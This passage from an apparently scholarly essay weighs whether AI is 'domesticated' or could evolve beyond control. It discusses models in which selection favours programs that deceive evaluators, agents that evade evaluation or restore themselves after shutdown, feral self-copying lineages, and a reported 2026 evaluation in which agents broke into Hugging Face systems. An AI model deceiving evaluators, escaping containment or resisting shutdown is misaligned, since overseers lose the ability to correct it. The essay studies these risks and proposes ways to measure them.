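Control over reproduction doesn't solve the problem either. The arithmetic agents in the token market were fully domesticated, with researchers controlling every price, removal and copy, but their answers still became mostly wrong. Relying on those answers could seriously harm a customer even if no AI was selfish, sought power or escaped control.

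Ofria's self-copying programs had no motives, yet they evolved ways past his test. This bears on the charge of circularity, because it shows that deceptive behaviour can build up over generations without a selfish intention to start it. The case also supports Boudry and Friederich in one respect, because Ofria eventually found a check that worked. But he could measure copying speed directly, whereas a firm that sells advice may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

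Boudry can call all this bad breeding, and he does treat AI bred for engagement as a familiar social harm, like cigarettes designed to be addictive. That may be the right description, but it makes the word "domesticated" much less reassuring. Unlike a tobacco company, which knows what it is selecting for, a customer who keeps the more persuasive of two advisers may not know that it is also the less truthful one.

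The biology behind the analogy is also unsettled. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species arose through a range of interactions, not only human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates them from other species. If so, calling AI domesticated doesn't by itself establish how firmly anyone controls it.

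### Whether AI can escape control over copying

The ecosystem scenario also has demanding requirements. AI systems would have to copy themselves without permission, the copies would have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and enough copies would have to find computing power to keep running. The experiments that Müller and colleagues cite address only the copying.

Computing power is a further obstacle. On the income that most self-funding agents earned in 2026, a feral population would soon die out unless it stole computing time or people chose to support it. Theft is a real possibility. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that during a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in on that scale is a serious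 failure of containment, but for evolution to follow, some agents would also have to remain outside and leave descendants that inherited whatever had helped them survive.

Boudry's side has a harder time accounting for models with openly available weights. Anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer can't take them back. People still choose which versions to run, as he says, but no single breeder can reverse a bad choice others have made.

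A long history of domestication does not guarantee that a species will stay domesticated. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, but that many have returned to it anyway. AI trained to be helpful might likewise do poorly on its own at first, yet still produce a few variants that can survive on their own.

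### A model of AIs that design their successors

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris has worked out what could happen if AI systems design their own descendants while people keep control of the computers. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives each program m a fitness fₘ, which is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n as its successor. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

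yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

People choose f, but Q depends on the programs. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, so a lineage never returns to an earlier design. This differs from standard models of DNA, in which mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. The programs in the model don't communicate and can't adjust their designs in response to other programs or to what people do.

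Fitness doesn't have to rise under these assumptions, because a program may design successors worse than itself. Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which averages the fitness of a program's descendants over many generations. Suppose program A triples its numbers once but its descendants only replace themselves, while program B replaces itself at first but its descendants double every generation. After three generations A has three descendants and B has four, and B's lead keeps growing.

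Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if two further conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The second condition, which he calls η-locking, allows a lineage that finds a very good design to keep it.

The effect on capability and honesty then depends on how people assign fitness. Suppose a program's fitness is its capability score plus its score for deceiving evaluators. An honest program with a capability of 8 has a fitness of 8, while a deceptive one with a capability of 7 and a deception score of 3 has a fitness of 10. If programs copy themselves exactly and in proportion to their fitness, deceptive programs increase by 25 per cent relative to honest ones each generation. If they start as one program in a hundred, they are the majority after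 21 generations. A program with a capability of 8 and a deception score of 3 would do better still, so selection eventually favours both capability and deception.

This result can happen without AI going feral, since people decide throughout which programs get computing power. It supports Müller and colleagues' worry while accepting most of Boudry and Friederich's description. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of relying on human judgement. That would help if the main problem is that evaluators are easily fooled, but an objective rule can still reward the wrong thing, as the token market's rule did.

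### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao ask when AI that benefits people would survive competition from AI that doesn't. In their model, an "aligned" agent uses some of its resources to help people, while a "self-directed" one uses everything for its own replication. If every AI lineage benefits equally when people prosper, the helpful lineages have less left for replication and gain no advantage over their competitors in return. Helping can spread only if people specifically favour the agents that help them.

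Shared failures could favor agents that help people. Agents in a lineage use the same weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop them all. If people prefer to restore the lineages that were useful, helping makes a lineage more likely to survive such a fault.

A small invented example shows how. In an ordinary generation, self-directed agents double in number and aligned ones grow by half. In one generation out of ten, on average, a fault stops the whole lineage. People restore every aligned agent but only a tenth of the self-directed ones. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

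0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(f + 0.1(1 − f))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A lineage with no aligned agents grows by about 48 per cent per generation over the long run, and one with only aligned agents by 44 per cent. The best mixture is 30 per cent aligned, which grows by 57 per cent. The answer changes quickly if more self-directed agents come back after a failure:

| Self-directed agents that recover | Aligned share that grows fastest |
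|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 31% or more | None |

Agents might recover because people restore the wrong ones or because the agents can restore themselves, and the effect in this example is the same either way. Likewise, in Lo and Zhao's full model, selection favours no alignment at all if the accuracy of human targeting falls below a minimum or AI self-sufficiency rises above a maximum.

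Both conditions can weaken over time. AI lineages may devote resources to restoring themselves, or grow so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking which agents deserve help, because checking takes effort and those who don't check still benefit. And people may not survive alongside a lineage that is only 30 per cent aligned, because it is still 70 per cent self-directed. But if AI can't recover without people, it weakens as the human population shrinks, so under the model's assumptions it can't drive that population to zero.

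Penalties have limits too. Suppose helping people uses 2 units of an agent's resource, evading evaluation entirely uses 5, and evaluators wrongly punish 10 per cent of helpful agents and catch half of the self-directed ones. Helping then loses the agent the fewest units on average only if the penalty is between 5 and 30 units. The agent does better by ignoring the rules if the penalty is smaller, and by evading evaluation if it is larger, because a mistaken punishment would then be too great a risk. Lo and Zhao find the same pattern in their model, and add that alignment established through penalties gradually disappears once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it in some other way.

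These results come from a model whose central assumption is hard to check. Customers drop services that have let them down, but there is little evidence on whether people restore AI systems after a failure according to how much good those systems did.

A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares how fast agents adapt under different kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, agents inherit fixed behaviour and only selection changes the population. In Lamarckian evolution, they also pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. But when agents test their variants against the wrong target, trying more variants only takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while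 their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. In a market, this correction would work only if customers eventually felt the consequences and could tell which agent had caused them.

### Users who copy more successful users

Boudry expects many breeders with different tastes to pull AI in different directions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated breeders who all want to do better than they are doing now. Each of 512 simulated users chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and one of two attitudes, "Collective" or "Selfish". The models had written strategies for each attitude and turned them into code beforehand, so the models didn't learn during the simulation.

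The users' programs played three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, the group's contributions double and everyone gets an equal share. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of them hold back.

After playing, each user compared results with one randomly chosen user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

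1 ÷ (1 + e^−(their payoff − own payoff))

Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, so a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and a far more successful one at most 73 per cent of the time. Users occasionally switched model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran every combination of game and group size 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time. Welfare below is the group's total payoff, scaled from 0 per cent (the lowest possible) to 100 per cent (the highest).

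| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If payoffs had made no difference, random copying and switching would have left the two attitudes equally common on average. Compared with that baseline, selfish users gained a large advantage in every game with groups of 64. The public goods game shows why group size matters, since a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective players, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

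In this simulation, people kept choosing the settings that had worked for somebody else, and most of them ended up worse off. This happened without any model becoming more selfish, and without any agent escaping control or going bankrupt. The result is a problem for the idea that many independent breeders will preserve variety, because competition can lead them all to adopt the same goal.

The simulation may exaggerate this effect. Its users cared only about payoffs, had no brand loyalty and could switch freely, and their programs couldn't communicate or build reputations. Real users also have reasons to avoid an assistant that makes enemies. The results were sensitive to how strongly payoffs influenced copying, although larger groups remained riskier throughout.

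### Observations that would tell the positions apart

Much of this dispute could be settled with records of which models people use and independent measurements of how those models behave. An investigator could check each month whether models that make more false claims gain users, after allowing for price and ability, and separately measure how each model changes when its developer updates it. If Boudry is right, updates should reverse most of the increase in false claims that users' choices cause, whereas if Hendrycks is right, developers that reverse it should lose users until they stop doing so.

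Boudry takes improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. Developers partly select for those scores, so checking his claim also requires unseen tests that don't influence which models are released. If scores on published and unseen tests rise together, developers are probably improving the behaviour itself. A widening gap between the two scores would suggest that developers are selecting models for their ability to pass the published tests.

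Researchers could test the argument about intelligence and control by giving successive models the same instructions to stop, accept a correction or stay within a restricted system, and recording how often each model complies. If compliance holds steady as ability rises, Boudry's comparison with chess programs looks sound. If compliance falls despite similar or greater effort by developers, Müller and colleagues' comparison with cattle is more useful.

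Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model. For feral AI, the assessment could record how many generations of copies an AI produces without anyone's approval, how much of their computing power the copies use without permission, and whether they inherit differences that affect how long they last. The strongest evidence would be a lineage whose later members survive shutdown attempts that reliably stopped their ancestors, even though no one redesigned them.
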